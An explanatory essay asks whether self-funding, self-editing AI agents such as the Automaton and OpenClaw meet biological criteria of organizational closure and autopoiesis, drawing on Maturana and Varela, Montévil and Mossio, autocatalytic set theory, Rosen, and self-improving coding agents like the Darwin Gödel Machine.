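# Self-Maintaining AI Agents and Organizational Closure: Code, Memory, Compute and the Question of Autonomy

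## Closure, autonomy and the parts of a language-model agent

A language-model agent is a language model (a program trained to produce text in reply to text) that a second program runs in a loop and supplies with tools and memory. Most such agents do work that people set them, on computers that people pay for. A few projects try to make the agent choose its own work and pay for its own computers. The developer Sigil Wen launched one of these, the Automaton, on 17 February 2026. In the launch post, reproduced in Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas*, Wen described it as the first AI to earn its own existence.

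A person starts Conway Research's *Automaton* by running a set-up routine that creates a cryptocurrency wallet and asks for a name and a first instruction. According to the documentation, the agent can then edit its own source code while it runs, install new tools and rewrite its description of itself in a file called SOUL.md. It pays for its computing from the wallet. As the balance falls, it switches to a cheaper model and drops inessential tasks, and at zero it stops. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) explains the practical reason for using cryptocurrency, which is that whoever holds the keys to a wallet controls its money, whereas a bank wants a verified person behind the account. The developers wrote the Automaton documentation themselves, and it includes no figures for what any copy of the agent has earned.

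Other people and companies supply much of the agent. Its text comes from models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, which Anthropic and OpenAI trained and run. Its human creator bought servers for the cloud service that hosts it, and it cannot alter a set of protected files that contain its basic rules. Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402 ?* reported that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, the network on which the agent has its wallet, objected at the launch that the claim of sovereignty was hard to reconcile with the use of models controlled by centralized companies. Buterin was concerned with who holds power over AI. His objection also raises the more general question of how much of itself a system must produce and maintain before it counts as governing itself, and whether dependence on other people's models, chips and electricity rules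 that out however capable the system becomes.

### The cell and the factory

Biologists studied a version of this question long before language models existed. In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self" and "making", for the property they thought set living things apart. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces components, which in turn keep regenerating the network and mark the system off from its surroundings as a distinct unit.

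The standard example is a cell. Its enzymes, the proteins that speed up particular reactions, turn nutrients into many products, including the fatty molecules that form the cell's membrane. The membrane holds the enzymes and their raw materials, which would otherwise disperse, close enough together for the reactions to continue. Both the membrane and the enzymes wear out, and the cell's own chemistry replaces them.

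The usual contrast to a self-maintaining system is a car factory, which turns steel and components into cars that do not repair its presses or roof. Maturana and Varela called such systems allopoietic, meaning that they make something other than themselves. But the contrast depends on where one draws the boundary. If the system includes the toolmakers, workers, suppliers and the customers whose money pays for repairs, it begins to look as if it maintains itself. Likewise, an agent together with Anthropic, a chip manufacturer and a power company is a much better candidate for self-production than an agent alone, though it is no longer obvious that the agent is what maintains itself.

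Varela later wanted a concept that applied beyond chemistry. In 1979 he proposed that every autonomous system is organizationally closed, which means, roughly, that its processes depend on one another for their own generation and together make up a recognizable unit. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), in *Autonomy*, point out that this is essentially the definition of autopoiesis without the implication that the processes must physically build and break down components. Software might meet this wider definition, but whether it could meet the narrower one is an old dispute. Several theorists, including Varela by 1997, held that a computational entity cannot be autopoietic in principle, although Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe had published a computer model of autopoiesis in 1974. Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026), in *Genealogies of organizational closure*, note that the system in that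 model did not produce its own essential catalysts, which came from outside.

### Closed does not mean sealed off

Theorists use "closure" to describe systems that still exchange matter and energy with their surroundings. A cell takes in food, gives off waste and heat, and dies if these exchanges stop. Rubin and colleagues trace the point to the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who in 1958 described systems "open to energy but closed to information and control", and to the psychologist Jean Piaget, who argued in 1967 that a system's closure and its exchanges with the outside belong to different levels. A cell gets sugar from outside, but itself produces the enzymes that determine what becomes of the sugar.

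In this literature, a constraint is something that channels a process while staying unchanged by it over the time the process takes. Enzymes are the textbook example. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) defines autonomy as a system's regenerating its own constraints from within "under material openness". Drawing electricity from the grid therefore does not by itself disqualify an agent, since electricity is to the agent roughly what sugar is to the cell. A finished set of model weights, the numbers that training fixes and that set the model's output for a given input, is much harder to class as food, because it largely determines what happens to everything else. The distinction is not clean in biology either, since animals take in some working molecules, such as vitamins, ready-made.

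Closure also differs from feedback, and Rubin and colleagues devote much of their history to separating the two. A thermostat compares a room's temperature with a set value and switches the heating accordingly. The causes form a loop, but nothing in the loop makes or repairs the thermostat. Conway Research describes the Automaton as thinking, acting, observing and repeating. This is a far more flexible kind of feedback than a thermostat's, but feedback alone does not establish who made the loop or who would repair it.

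Organisms also differ from things that merely persist because their parts are precarious. The parts of a cell would decay or stop if the rest of the network did not keep them going. López-Díaz and Gershenson describe constraints that act, decay and get rebuilt, each on its own timescale. They observe that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behaviour, so an observer can learn little from stability alone about whether a system has any stake in the outcome. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, describe precariousness as the need to find food, to avoid becoming food, and to work continuously against entropy by synthesizing one's own components. They conclude that an AI agent could neither maintain itself nor generate its own hardware. They examine no particular agent, and their claim about self-maintenance can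 now be checked, at least for software.

Running out of money is a weaker condition than precariousness. In September 2026 the podcast host Conor Bronsdon paid an agent on a platform called iLands five dollars for an article about its own upkeep, and then three more for a longer version. The text, published in *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its 'Life'* (Bronsdon, 2026), compares the agent's credit balance to a metabolism. Yet by the agent's own account, when the balance reaches zero it enters a state called Deep Rest, in which everything stays intact until someone adds credit. A starving cell can't pause like this (spores and frozen embryos are special exceptions), because its components break down once the processes that renewed them stop. An idle agent's files stay as they were. The disks that hold them decay slowly, and a hosting company's staff replace them.

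### Two senses of autonomy

People who build robots and people who study cells have long used "autonomous" to mean different things, and Froese and colleagues sorted these uses into two groups. Behavioural autonomy concerns what a system does: whether it can act stably and flexibly in its surroundings without continuing direction, even if a designer decided what the system is and what it is for. Standards within this group vary widely. Some engineers have applied the word even to a remotely controlled Mars rover. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks used it for robots that carry all their energy and computing on board, a standard by which an agent that calls a model in a distant data centre would not qualify. Others require the system to pursue goals, to devise them, or to cope reliably with a real environment.

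Constitutive autonomy concerns what a system is, specifically whether it produces and maintains itself. The idea comes from work on autopoiesis. Varela, Maturana and Uribe argued in 1974 that robots are "by constitution non-autonomous", because the processes that produce and maintain them are unrelated to how they operate.

An agent could have a great deal of behavioural autonomy and no constitutive autonomy. Suppose an operator makes every file of an Automaton read-only, pays for the server by standing order and has an engineer restart the machine after each crash. The agent could still write code and answer customers without being told what to do next, but it would have produced no part of itself. A bacterium is closer to the opposite case, since it has few behaviours but builds nearly all of itself. Evidence that agents can work unsupervised for longer, or on harder problems, is therefore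 evidence only of behavioural autonomy.

Froese and colleagues argue that behavioural criteria are often so easy to meet that they risk making the word "autonomy" meaningless, while constitutive criteria are precise but exclude almost everything artificial. They propose treating the two as separate dimensions of a single continuum, but they face the problem that the constitutive dimension may not have degrees. Varela wrote in 1979 that a system is either autopoietic or not, and that no intermediate systems can exist. Froese and colleagues contrast this with the philosopher Mark Bickhard's view that autonomy depends on how, and how much, a system actively contributes to its own persistence. They also cite a proposal by Xabier Barandiaran and Alvaro Moreno that autonomy grows as a system generates more of its own constraints.

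Varela's and Bickhard's views differ on an agent that writes its own memory and code but depends on a company for its weights. On Varela's view, it has no constitutive autonomy and has made no progress towards any, while on Bickhard's it has some. In 2007, Froese and colleagues judged that artificial systems had become more autonomous in their behaviour since the first European artificial life conference more than a decade earlier, but that the vast majority of the research had not addressed constitutive autonomy.

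### The layers of an agent

Asking how much of itself an agent produces requires a list of parts. Five layers are enough for most purposes.

| Layer | What it is | In the Automaton |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers that training fixes and that determine the model's output for a given input | Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others, which the agent calls over a network |
| Scaffolding | The program around the model: prompts, tools, control loop and tests | Source code that the agent may edit, except for the protected files |
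| Persistent memory | Files or databases that outlast a session and feed into later ones | SOUL.md and a database of the agent's state |
| Host | The physical or rented computer on which the agent runs | A Linux machine on Conway Cloud |
| Power and hardware | Electricity, chips, disks and the buildings that house them | Conway's servers, and the data centres that run the models |

Scaffolding can be simple. Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* describes OpenClaw, an open-source platform on which many people run personal agents, as a set of standing instructions for the model, a connector to services such as email and a calendar, and a timer. The instructions are in seven plain text files, including one for the agent's identity and one for its long-term memory. Any agent with permission to write text files can change them. But a person had to set up the host in that post, a small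 Nvidia computer called a Jetson, by fetching an old laptop and installing the operating system by hand.

The weights are easy to separate from the rest of the agent. According to UNU's *the lobster in the machine*, an OpenClaw user can connect the platform to a company's model over the internet or to one that runs locally, while the memory files stay on the user's own disk. An agent that calls a company's model has no access to the weights. With a local model, the weights are a large file on the host, which an agent with sufficient permissions could copy, delete or replace, but this would not mean that the agent had made them. No part of a cell separates so easily from the rest. Because the model is so easy to swap, it is unclear whether the agent that continues afterwards is the same one.

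The boundary between scaffolding and memory is blurred. SOUL.md functions as scaffolding, since it goes into the model's instructions and shapes what the model does, but it is also memory, because the agent wrote it in an earlier session. Such files are the clearest case of an agent helping to write the instructions that later govern it.

### One working cycle

An OpenClaw agent is switched off most of the time. By default, a timer called the "heartbeat" goes off every thirty minutes, and the scaffolding assembles the input for a new call to the model. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* documents a set-up in which the program inserts a file of general instructions and a file about tools on every turn. A few lines in the general instructions direct the model to open its identity file, long-term memory and daily logs before doing anything else. In *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026),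 the agents run on a modified OpenClaw, and the program inserts the identity files directly instead.

The input also includes a checklist of things to look into. The model returns text that may contain a request to run a command, fetch a page or send a message. The model cannot do these things itself, so the scaffolding carries out the request, appends the result to the session record and sends the longer record back to the model, which returns more text. During the session, one of the requests is usually to change a file, perhaps by adding an entry to the daily log or correcting the long-term memory, and the scaffolding writes the change to disk. The cycle repeats until the output contains no request. The session then ends, and nothing happens until the next heartbeat or incoming message.

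A session doesn't change the model's weights, and each call starts with no trace of the last one except what the scaffolding puts into the input. Even within a session, the model can continue its work only because the scaffolding sends the record back each time. Masumori and colleagues call the model "stateless" for this reason. One of their agents described itself in similar terms, as a self without memory that reads its predecessor's diary at each waking and puts itself together again.

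Any continuity the agent has therefore comes from its files. The files shape the model's output, the output changes the files, and the changed files shape the output the next time the agent runs. Unlike a thermostat, this cycle produces a condition of its own continuation. Masumori and colleagues call it a "limited but operational self-reconstructive loop". It is limited in that it depends on the model's weights but does not produce or change them. The same is true of the control loop, unless the agent has permission to edit it. The researchers also often stepped in when these agents needed accounts opened or something broke.

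We therefore need to establish, layer by layer, which parts an agent produces or repairs and which it only uses or pays someone else to maintain. We also need to ask whether it matters that the agent does not produce the rest. Soto and Sonnenschein think it matters decisively, and they apply the same standard to living matter. They do not consider a virus an agent, because it can replicate only with the machinery of a host cell. A defender of the agents can answer that every organism lives on things it did not make. The disagreement is then about whether weights, servers and chips are supplies that an autonomous system may take from outside, or parts that it would have to make for itself.

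## How to test whether a set of parts is closed

Deciding whether model weights and servers are supplies or parts requires a stricter idea of dependence than the everyday one. Montévil and Mossio (2015) provide one in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*. They thought Maturana and Varela had never said exactly what closure consists in, which made it hard to distinguish a living cell from the many other causal cycles in nature. Their account starts with single constraints, then explains how one constraint depends on another, and then defines closure.

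### Constraints and time scales

C is a constraint on a process that turns A into B, at the scale τ that the process characteristically takes, if two conditions hold. A must turn into B differently when C acts on the process, and the features of C that make the difference must stay unchanged during the process. Enzymes, the textbook case, can quickly bring about a reaction that might otherwise take centuries. Blood vessels also meet both conditions, because oxygen would only diffuse without them and they keep their shape while the blood circulates.

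Something is a constraint only in relation to a particular process and time scale. An enzyme changes briefly while it binds to the molecule it works on, and it breaks down over longer periods, so it counts as a constraint only on time scales in between. ATP, the molecule that carries energy around a cell, can be either material or a constraint, depending on the process. A reaction that runs on ATP's energy consumes it, so ATP is material for that reaction. In the transfer of energy from sugar to the reaction, ATP ends as it began and counts as a constraint.

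The parts of an agent change roles in the same way. Scaffolding stays fixed during a session and shapes what happens in it, but if the agent rewrites it every night, then over a week it is a product. Model weights stay fixed through millions of replies, but over a training run they are the product.

Montévil and Mossio add that a constraint passes no energy or matter to the process it channels. They argue that this holds even for the heart, which pushes the blood, because the energy comes from chemical fuel in the muscle cells. In their account, the constraint is the heart's architecture, which directs this energy and is nearly the same after each beat. One could similarly divide a computer into the current and the circuits that direct it, but whether a host is then a resource or a constraint needs a separate argument.

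### Dependence and closure in a small cell

Constraints wear out, so something has to replace or repair them. One constraint depends on another when the second channels a process that produces the features the first needs to work. For example, enzymes depend on ribosomes, which build the cell's proteins, and on messenger RNA, the copy of a gene that ribosomes read. Building an enzyme doesn't use up the ribosomes or the messenger RNA.

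A dependence is direct if no later process contributes to the feature in question. Messenger RNA directly affects how many copies of a protein the cell makes. It affects the protein's final shape only indirectly, because other proteins act on the shape afterwards.

A set of constraints is closed if each member depends directly on another member and helps, directly or indirectly, to produce another member. Montévil and Mossio also require that the set cannot be split into two closed sets; otherwise, two unrelated bacteria would count as one system. They call this "strict closure" and usually mean it when they write "closure".

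A much simplified cell, worked here as an illustration, meets the definition with four constraints:

| Constraint | Process it channels | What directly helps to make it | What it helps to make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enzymes | Nutrients become membrane lipids and other products | Ribosomes, which build them | The membrane and the ribosomes |
| Ribosomes | Amino acids become proteins | Enzymes, which make the ribosomes' RNA | Enzymes and transporters |
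| Membrane | Molecules stay close together instead of drifting off | Enzymes, which make its lipids | Enzymes, whose ingredients it holds in |
| Transporters | Nutrients cross the membrane | Ribosomes, which build them | Enzymes, by letting in amino acids |

Sugar and amino acids are missing from the left-hand column because the cell consumes them, and other things may be missing because the cell does not make them. Montévil and Mossio give an abstract example with five constraints, of which three form a closed set. A fourth depends on the set but produces nothing in it, and a fifth helps to produce a member but does not depend on the set. The three remain closed despite the other two. In an agent, a log file that nothing reads would resemble the fourth, and model weights bought from outside would resemble the fifth. Montévil and Mossio state that closure always holds against a background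 that includes external constraints, so an agent does not fail their test merely because somebody else made its weights.

They also observe that a closed set must mix time scales. At least one member has to work more slowly than the process that makes it, and at least one has to work faster. The enzyme alkaline phosphatase is an example of the slow kind. A cell makes it quickly, but it governs the hardening of bone, which takes much longer. For a simple ring, the requirement follows from arithmetic. Let τᵢ be the time scale on which member i works, and let member i+1 be the one that makes it. The differences τᵢ − τᵢ₊₁ add up to zero around the ring, so unless they are all zero, some are positive and others negative.

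### A candle flame

A candle flame also keeps itself going, through a circle of causes. Its heat melts wax, the melted wax climbs the wick and vaporizes, and the burning vapour gives off more heat. The wax, oxygen and heat all belong to the process, because the flame consumes the wax and oxygen, and the heat is energy passing from one stage to the next. The wick is a constraint, because it channels the wax and hardly changes in the time a drop takes to climb it. But the flame does not make the wick, and slowly destroys it, so the constraints do not form a circle.

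Montévil and Mossio make this argument about the water cycle. Clouds, rain, rivers and sea turn into one another, but the cycle produces neither the ground nor the sun. Corti (2023) points out in *Organizational normativity and teleology* that the sun can be read as a constraint, because it makes rain possible without rain affecting it.

The flame is less clear-cut than the water cycle. Hot gas rises from it and draws in fresh air, and this pattern of flow persists while the gas passes through. Someone could reasonably call the pattern a constraint that the flame produces for itself. But it would be a single constraint, and the definition requires each member to depend on another. Mossio and Bich (2017) consider closure outside biology "highly unlikely" in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*. They say simpler kinds of self-determination are controversial, particularly in systems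 that, like a flame, hold their form only while energy flows through them.

### Whether a small loop is enough

The enzymes and ribosomes in the cell above already form a loop of two, which would be closed by itself if any loop sufficed. To avoid this, Montévil and Mossio use "closed" only for the largest set of mutually dependent constraints in the best available description. The heart and the lungs depend on each other, for example, but only the whole set of organs is closed. This rules out small loops inside bigger ones, though a small loop that isn't part of a bigger one can still count as closed.

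Programmers can easily build such loops. Suppose two scripts run on a server where a clean-up job deletes one of them every night, and each script reinstalls the other whenever it is missing. Copying a file doesn't change the script that copies it, so both scripts are constraints. Each depends directly on the other, and the pair can't be split into two closed sets. If the scripts take different amounts of time to copy each other, the loop also has the mixture of time scales. With the server and its operating system as external constraints, the scripts seem to meet the definition.

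Few people would call this pair autonomous. Montévil and Mossio don't have to call it alive, because they say that a closed system need not be an organism and leave open whether closure is sufficient for life. The example matters for agents because an agent whose memory helps it write scaffolding, and whose scaffolding maintains its memory, might pass the test just as easily.

Larger loops bring back the problem of the car factory, since an agent and all its suppliers and customers might count as one closed system. The requirement of direct dependence prevents this. Montévil and Mossio imagine a group of people in which some hunt and others cook. Everyone lives off both activities, but other processes come between the hunt and the upkeep of anyone's body, so the dependence on hunting is presumably indirect and the group is not strictly closed. The link is even less direct when an agent pays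 a company that pays an engineer who replaces a disk. This argument depends heavily on the requirement, and Montévil and Mossio acknowledge that they give no theoretical justification for it.

Montévil and Mossio do offer a way to treat closure as a matter of degree. Two organisms in a close symbiosis may depend on each other directly, in which case only the pair is closed. To distinguish the individuals, Montévil and Mossio imagine a volume of space that starts inside one cell and grows, and they count the dependences it takes in. The number added at each step rises as the volume fills the cell, drops at the cell's edge and rises again in the next cell. They call this measure the tendency to closure, and conjecture that it is lower for a biofilm (a mat of bacteria) than for a single bacterium. The method would be hard to use on an agent that keeps its files on one machine and calls a model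 in a data centre hundreds of miles away, because there is no obvious volume to grow.

### The objection that closure admits too much

*An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, 2009) uses closure to define biological functions. On this account, the heart's function is to pump blood because pumping is part of the closed organization that maintains the organism, and therefore the heart. The philosopher Justin Garson objected that accounts of this kind count too many things as functions. One of his examples is a gas leak in a laboratory that knocks out any scientist who comes to seal it. The leak persists because of what the gas does, yet nobody thinks the gas has the function of protecting the leak. Another example is panic disorder, in which each attack makes further attacks more likely.

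The full definitions deal with both cases. The crack in the pipe channels the gas, but the gas neither makes nor repairs the crack and only stops someone from closing it. Panic disorder occurs in a person, and the rule about the largest set means looking for closure in the whole person. However, each answer relies on an extra condition, and the two scripts suggest that a determined critic can find an example that fits any set of conditions.

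Another defence is to drop the claim that closure defines life or function and treat the theory as a framework for building models. On this view, the theory simplifies on purpose, like the idealized engines of thermodynamics, and biologists should judge it by the experiments and explanations it leads to. Montévil and Ana Soto used it to model how mammary cells grown in a three-dimensional culture organize themselves into tissue. They treated the cells, their nutrients and the mechanical forces between them as interacting constraints, which an experimenter can add or remove to learn what each one does. If the framework helps with work like this, it matters little that someone could also apply it to a gas leak.

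That is a good defence of the theory as biology, but it makes the theory less decisive about agents. Whoever builds the model chooses which things count as constraints, over what period, and what to leave in the background. The claim that an agent is closed is incomplete without these choices. Montévil and Mossio themselves accept that every actual description of closure is partial.

### Autocatalytic sets

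A related theory from origin-of-life research makes the choice of background explicit. Stuart Kauffman proposed in 1971 that life might have begun with a set of molecules that speed up one another's formation, which he called an autocatalytic set. The mathematical version is called a "reflexively autocatalytic and food-generated set", or RAF. *A Concise and Formal Definition of RAF Sets and the RAF Algorithm* (Hordijk, 2023) traces it to work by Mike Steel in 2000 and by Hordijk and Steel in 2004.

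The theory starts from a list of molecule types, a list of reactions, a record of which molecules catalyse (speed up) which reactions, and a food set of molecules that we may assume the environment provides. *Autocatalytic Networks at the Basis of Life's Origin and Organization* defines a RAF as a group of reactions that meets two conditions. Every reaction must have at least one catalyst that is in the food set or that the group produces, and every ingredient must be obtainable from the food set by reactions in the group.

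*Autocatalytic sets in a partitioned biochemical network* (2013) uses one small network to show several ways a group can fail. In one group, a reaction has no catalyst. In another, every reaction has a catalyst, but the group has no way to make one of the catalysts. A third group can make all its catalysts but has no way to make one of its ingredients. Removing the reactions that cause these failures leaves a group of four that is a RAF.

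Hordijk and Steel's algorithm finds the largest RAF in any network, if there is one:

1. Start with all the reactions.
2. Work out everything that the remaining reactions can make from the food set. For this step only ingredients matter, so catalysts are ignored.
3. Strike out each reaction that has an ingredient missing from the result, or that has no catalyst in it.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop when a round removes nothing.

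In symbols, let F be the food set, Rᵢ the reactions left after i rounds, and cl(F, Rᵢ) everything that those reactions can make from F, together with F itself. Then

Rᵢ₊₁ = {r ∈ Rᵢ : all ingredients of r and at least one catalyst of r are in cl(F, Rᵢ)}.

The rounds are necessary because removing one reaction may remove the only source of something that another reaction needs. If no reactions are left at the end, the network contains no RAF, as *Minimal autocatalytic networks* (2012) states. The calculation is quick. *Required Levels of Catalysis for Emergence of Autocatalytic Sets* gives a worst-case running time on the order of n² log n for n reactions, and less than n² on average in practice.

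A RAF can also contain small loops. *Autocatalytic Sets Arising in a Combinatorial Model of Chemical Evolution* describes a RAF in which a group of four reactions and a group of two are also RAFs. According to *The Structure of Autocatalytic Sets* (2012), the number of RAFs that contain no smaller RAF can grow exponentially with the size of the whole. Choosing the largest RAF resembles Montévil and Mossio's rule, but the largest RAF is the union of all the others, so it may consist of unconnected pieces.

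A RAF need not contain a loop. If the food set includes both the ingredients and the catalyst of a reaction, that reaction is a RAF on its own, even though its product contributes nothing to it. An empty result is therefore informative, but a surviving set may be circular or may just be well supplied by the food set.

### A toy agent

The following calculation uses a hypothetical agent with two steps. The memory step turns incoming data into memory, and the rewriting step turns memory into new scaffolding. Each step needs the model weights, the host and existing scaffolding as catalysts, all at the same time.

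Requiring a step's catalysts "all at once" means changing the theory slightly. Under the ordinary rule, a reaction needs only one of its catalysts, so the agent could write memories with a host and no model. *Self-generating autocatalytic networks* (Huson, Xavier and Steel, 2024) extends the theory to reactions that require several catalysts together. The toy agent uses this version, so the test removes a step if any of its catalysts is missing.

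Suppose the food set contains the data, the weights and the host. The agent can make memory from data and scaffolding from memory, so every ingredient and catalyst is available, and the algorithm keeps both steps. The steps form a real loop because the scaffolding helps to make its own replacement.

If we take the weights out of the food set, the agent has to make them. Both steps need weights and neither produces them, so the algorithm removes both in the first round and no steps remain.

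Suppose we add a training step to the agent, which turns data into weights with a training cluster (the large group of computers on which developers train models) as its catalyst. In the first round, the memory and rewriting steps stay because the weights count as obtainable, but the training step is removed because nothing supplies or makes the cluster. In the second round, the other two steps are removed as well because the weights no longer have a source. All three steps stay only if the cluster is in the food set.

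| Taken as given | Steps | First round removes | Second round removes | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data, weights, host | Memory, rewriting | Nothing | – | Both steps |
| Data, host | Memory, rewriting | Both steps | – | Nothing |
| Data, host | Memory, rewriting, training | Training | Memory, rewriting | Nothing |
| Data, host, training cluster | Memory, rewriting, training | Nothing | – | All three steps |

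The agent does the same things in the top two rows, but the result changes from complete success to complete failure because the list of what it may take for granted is different. Making the agent smarter would not change either result unless it also gave the agent a way to produce its weights.

Even in the favourable case, the agent needs scaffolding to write its first scaffolding. The algorithm allows this because it ignores catalysts when it works out what the agent can make. That is reasonable in chemistry, where a reaction can often happen slowly without its catalyst and so start the loop. Scaffolding doesn't appear slowly without existing scaffolding, so someone has to supply the first version. This need not count heavily against the agent, since every living cell got its first ribosomes from a parent cell. The calculation only tests whether the loop can continue once it has started.

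The result of the test depends on what goes in the food set. In chemistry, the food set contains whatever the environment supplies regardless of what the system does, and a file of weights that anyone can download fits that description fairly well. *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*, by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, suggests treating a computer's electrical configuration as the self-maintaining system and its hardware as that system's environment. Such choices are legitimate, but they make the test easy to pass. If the scaffolding is also in the food set, a program that only takes notes counts as a RAF, even though its notes never help to maintain anything.

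Montévil and Mossio's definition would exclude the note-taker, because its notes produce no other part. It might well admit the agent in the top row, whose memory and scaffolding each help to produce the other while the weights and host remain external constraints. (The algorithm treats memory as an ingredient, but reading a file does not use it up, so memory can be a constraint under their definition.) To exclude this agent too, a critic has to argue that the weights contribute too much to count as background, and neither formalism gives a threshold for that contribution.

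### Autocatalysis inside the model

In *Autocatalytic Constraint Closure as an Organizational Principle for Machine Consciousness*, Vieira and Gabora (2026) apply the same mathematics to what happens inside a model. Representations replace molecules, and operations on them replace reactions. The food set is the input text and what the model learned in training. They define closure as the presence of a RAF among the representations, and suggest that persistent closure may be necessary for machine consciousness.

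They focus particularly on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt while its weights stay the same. They hypothesize that the prompt sets off a temporary RAF, which dissolves when the prompt changes. They conclude that present systems have autocatalytic organization only in a limited, task-specific form, and lack closure that persists across contexts. They do not consider agents with memory files, which could restore much of the same context at the start of each session.

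Their experiments give this hypothesis little support. In one, they simulated a random network of 20 elements and 50 possible reactions, with three elements in the food set. The largest RAF had fewer than five reactions when the chance of an element catalysing a reaction was below about 0.12, and included most of the network when the chance was above about 0.15. The simulation involved no language model. In another, they trained a very small model on an artificial language and found that its attention (the weighting of how much each part of the input affects each result) became more concentrated. Vieira and Gabora interpret this as a RAF forming, but they did not run the algorithm on the model, and attention could become more concentrated without a RAF. They present the experiments as illustrations and leave computing RAFs in larger models to future work. Even a positive result would be about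 a model whose training had already supplied what it needed, as in the top row of the toy calculation.

### Rosen's stricter standard

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen left less room for choosing a convenient background. He described a process as a mapping f from A to B, where A is the material cause of B and f, which does the transforming, is the efficient cause. In *Life Itself* (1991) he held that a material system is an organism if and only if it is "closed to efficient ...", meaning that the system itself produces every efficient cause within it. Montévil and Mossio took their idea of closure largely from Rosen but found his version too abstract to apply, because it gives little help in identifying the efficient causes in an actual cell.

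In a language model they are easier to find. A is the prompt, B is the reply, and f is the computation that the weights determine. Training produced f, so the training process is a further efficient cause and needs a maker, as does whatever made it. For the toy agent, this regress began when the training step needed a cluster. Rosen thought that organisms avoid the regress because the products of their metabolism rebuild both the catalysts and whatever rebuilds the catalysts. An agent that gets its weights from a company does not avoid it. Someone who claims the agent is closed could still place the weights outside the system, but the system would then exclude the part that writes all its text.

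Rosen also concluded that no computer can fully simulate a system closed in this way, and that an organism is therefore not a machine. If he was right, software can be ruled out without examining its parts. Others have disputed the mathematics. In 2009 Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart expressed Rosen's closure in the lambda calculus, a standard formalism for describing computations, and argued that nothing in principle prevents a computer from simulating it. María Luz Cárdenas and colleagues reviewed the mathematical arguments in 2010. They considered it uncontroversial that an organism must make its own catalysts, and attributed most of the dispute to the claim about simulation.

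The dispute over Rosen's claim has limited bearing on agents. A program that perfectly simulated a closed cell would show that Rosen was wrong about computability, but a factory would still have made the chips it ran on. Whether an agent's weights, host and power supply help to produce one another depends on physical processes and the people who maintain the equipment.

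## Agents that rewrite their own scaffolding

Scaffolding is the easiest of an agent's five layers for the agent to produce, because language models are good at writing programs. Since 2023, researchers have built many agents that rewrite their own scaffolding, usually to raise scores on programming tests. Closure requires that an agent's present scaffolding help make or repair its later scaffolding and that the agent depend on the result, so a higher test score is not evidence of closure.

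### From proof to trial

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that starts with a formal description of its own code and goal. It searches for proofs about itself and rewrites part of its code only after proving that the change will raise its expected utility, the quantity it is supposed to maximize. The proof search is part of the code, so the machine can rewrite that too. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the machine could not feasibly be implemented until capable language-model agents appeared, and later designs such as the Darwin Gödel Machine dropped the proof requirement.

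*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) explains why it is impractical to prove that a change to an agent will help. Suppose someone gives a coding agent a new tool for running tests. Whether the tool helps depends on the model's training and the task, and a tool that suits one set-up may confuse the agent in another. Since nobody can deduce the effect in advance, the practical approach is to try the tool and measure the results.

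Eric Zelikman and colleagues took this approach in the Self-Taught Optimizer (2023). Their system starts with an "improver", a short program that takes another program and a way of scoring it, and asks a language model for better versions. The researchers then gave the improver its own code to improve. Xie reports in *Dalek* (2026) that average performance rose over successive rounds with GPT-4 but fell when the model was weaker. The outcome therefore depended on the language model's weights, which the improver could not change.

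Using trials instead of proof also requires a mechanism for running the trials and a criterion for success. In most of the systems that followed, the agent cannot edit either.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues start with one simple coding agent: a language model with a tool for running shell commands and a tool for viewing and overwriting whole files. An outer program keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only this one. It runs for 80 iterations, and each iteration produces one new agent in five steps:

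1. Choose a parent. The program picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few working children.
2. Find a weakness. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and its log from a failed task, and writes a request for one general improvement.
3. Change the code. The parent carries out the request on its own codebase, which creates a new agent. The parent itself stays in the archive as it was.
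4. Test the child. On the main benchmark, the child attempts ten tasks, then 50 more if it passes that stage. The most promising agents go on to 200 tasks in total.
5. Keep or discard it. The child enters the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The first step follows a formula. For an agent that solves a fraction α of its tasks and has n working children, the weight is

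w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

and its chance of selection is its share of the total weight. An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5. Once it has nine working children, its weight is 0.05, about the same as that of a childless agent that solves a fifth of its tasks. The program therefore keeps going back to weaker agents that it has neglected. This paid off on the main benchmark, where the ancestors of the best final agent included two that had scored below their own parents.

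The agent does less of this itself than the term "self-modification" suggests. In these experiments, the o1 model chose the improvements and the agent implemented them. o1 could see the benchmark's private tests, and its instructions included advice from the researchers, such as a ban on endless loops. Zhang and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to letting the agent diagnose itself.

They used two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot consists of programming exercises in several languages. They also ran versions of the system with parts removed:

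| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always branches from the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

These scores come from subsets of the benchmarks. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were ordinary software engineering. For example, the agents learned to view part of a file and replace a few lines instead of overwriting the whole file. They also learned to make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best one. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost around $22,000.

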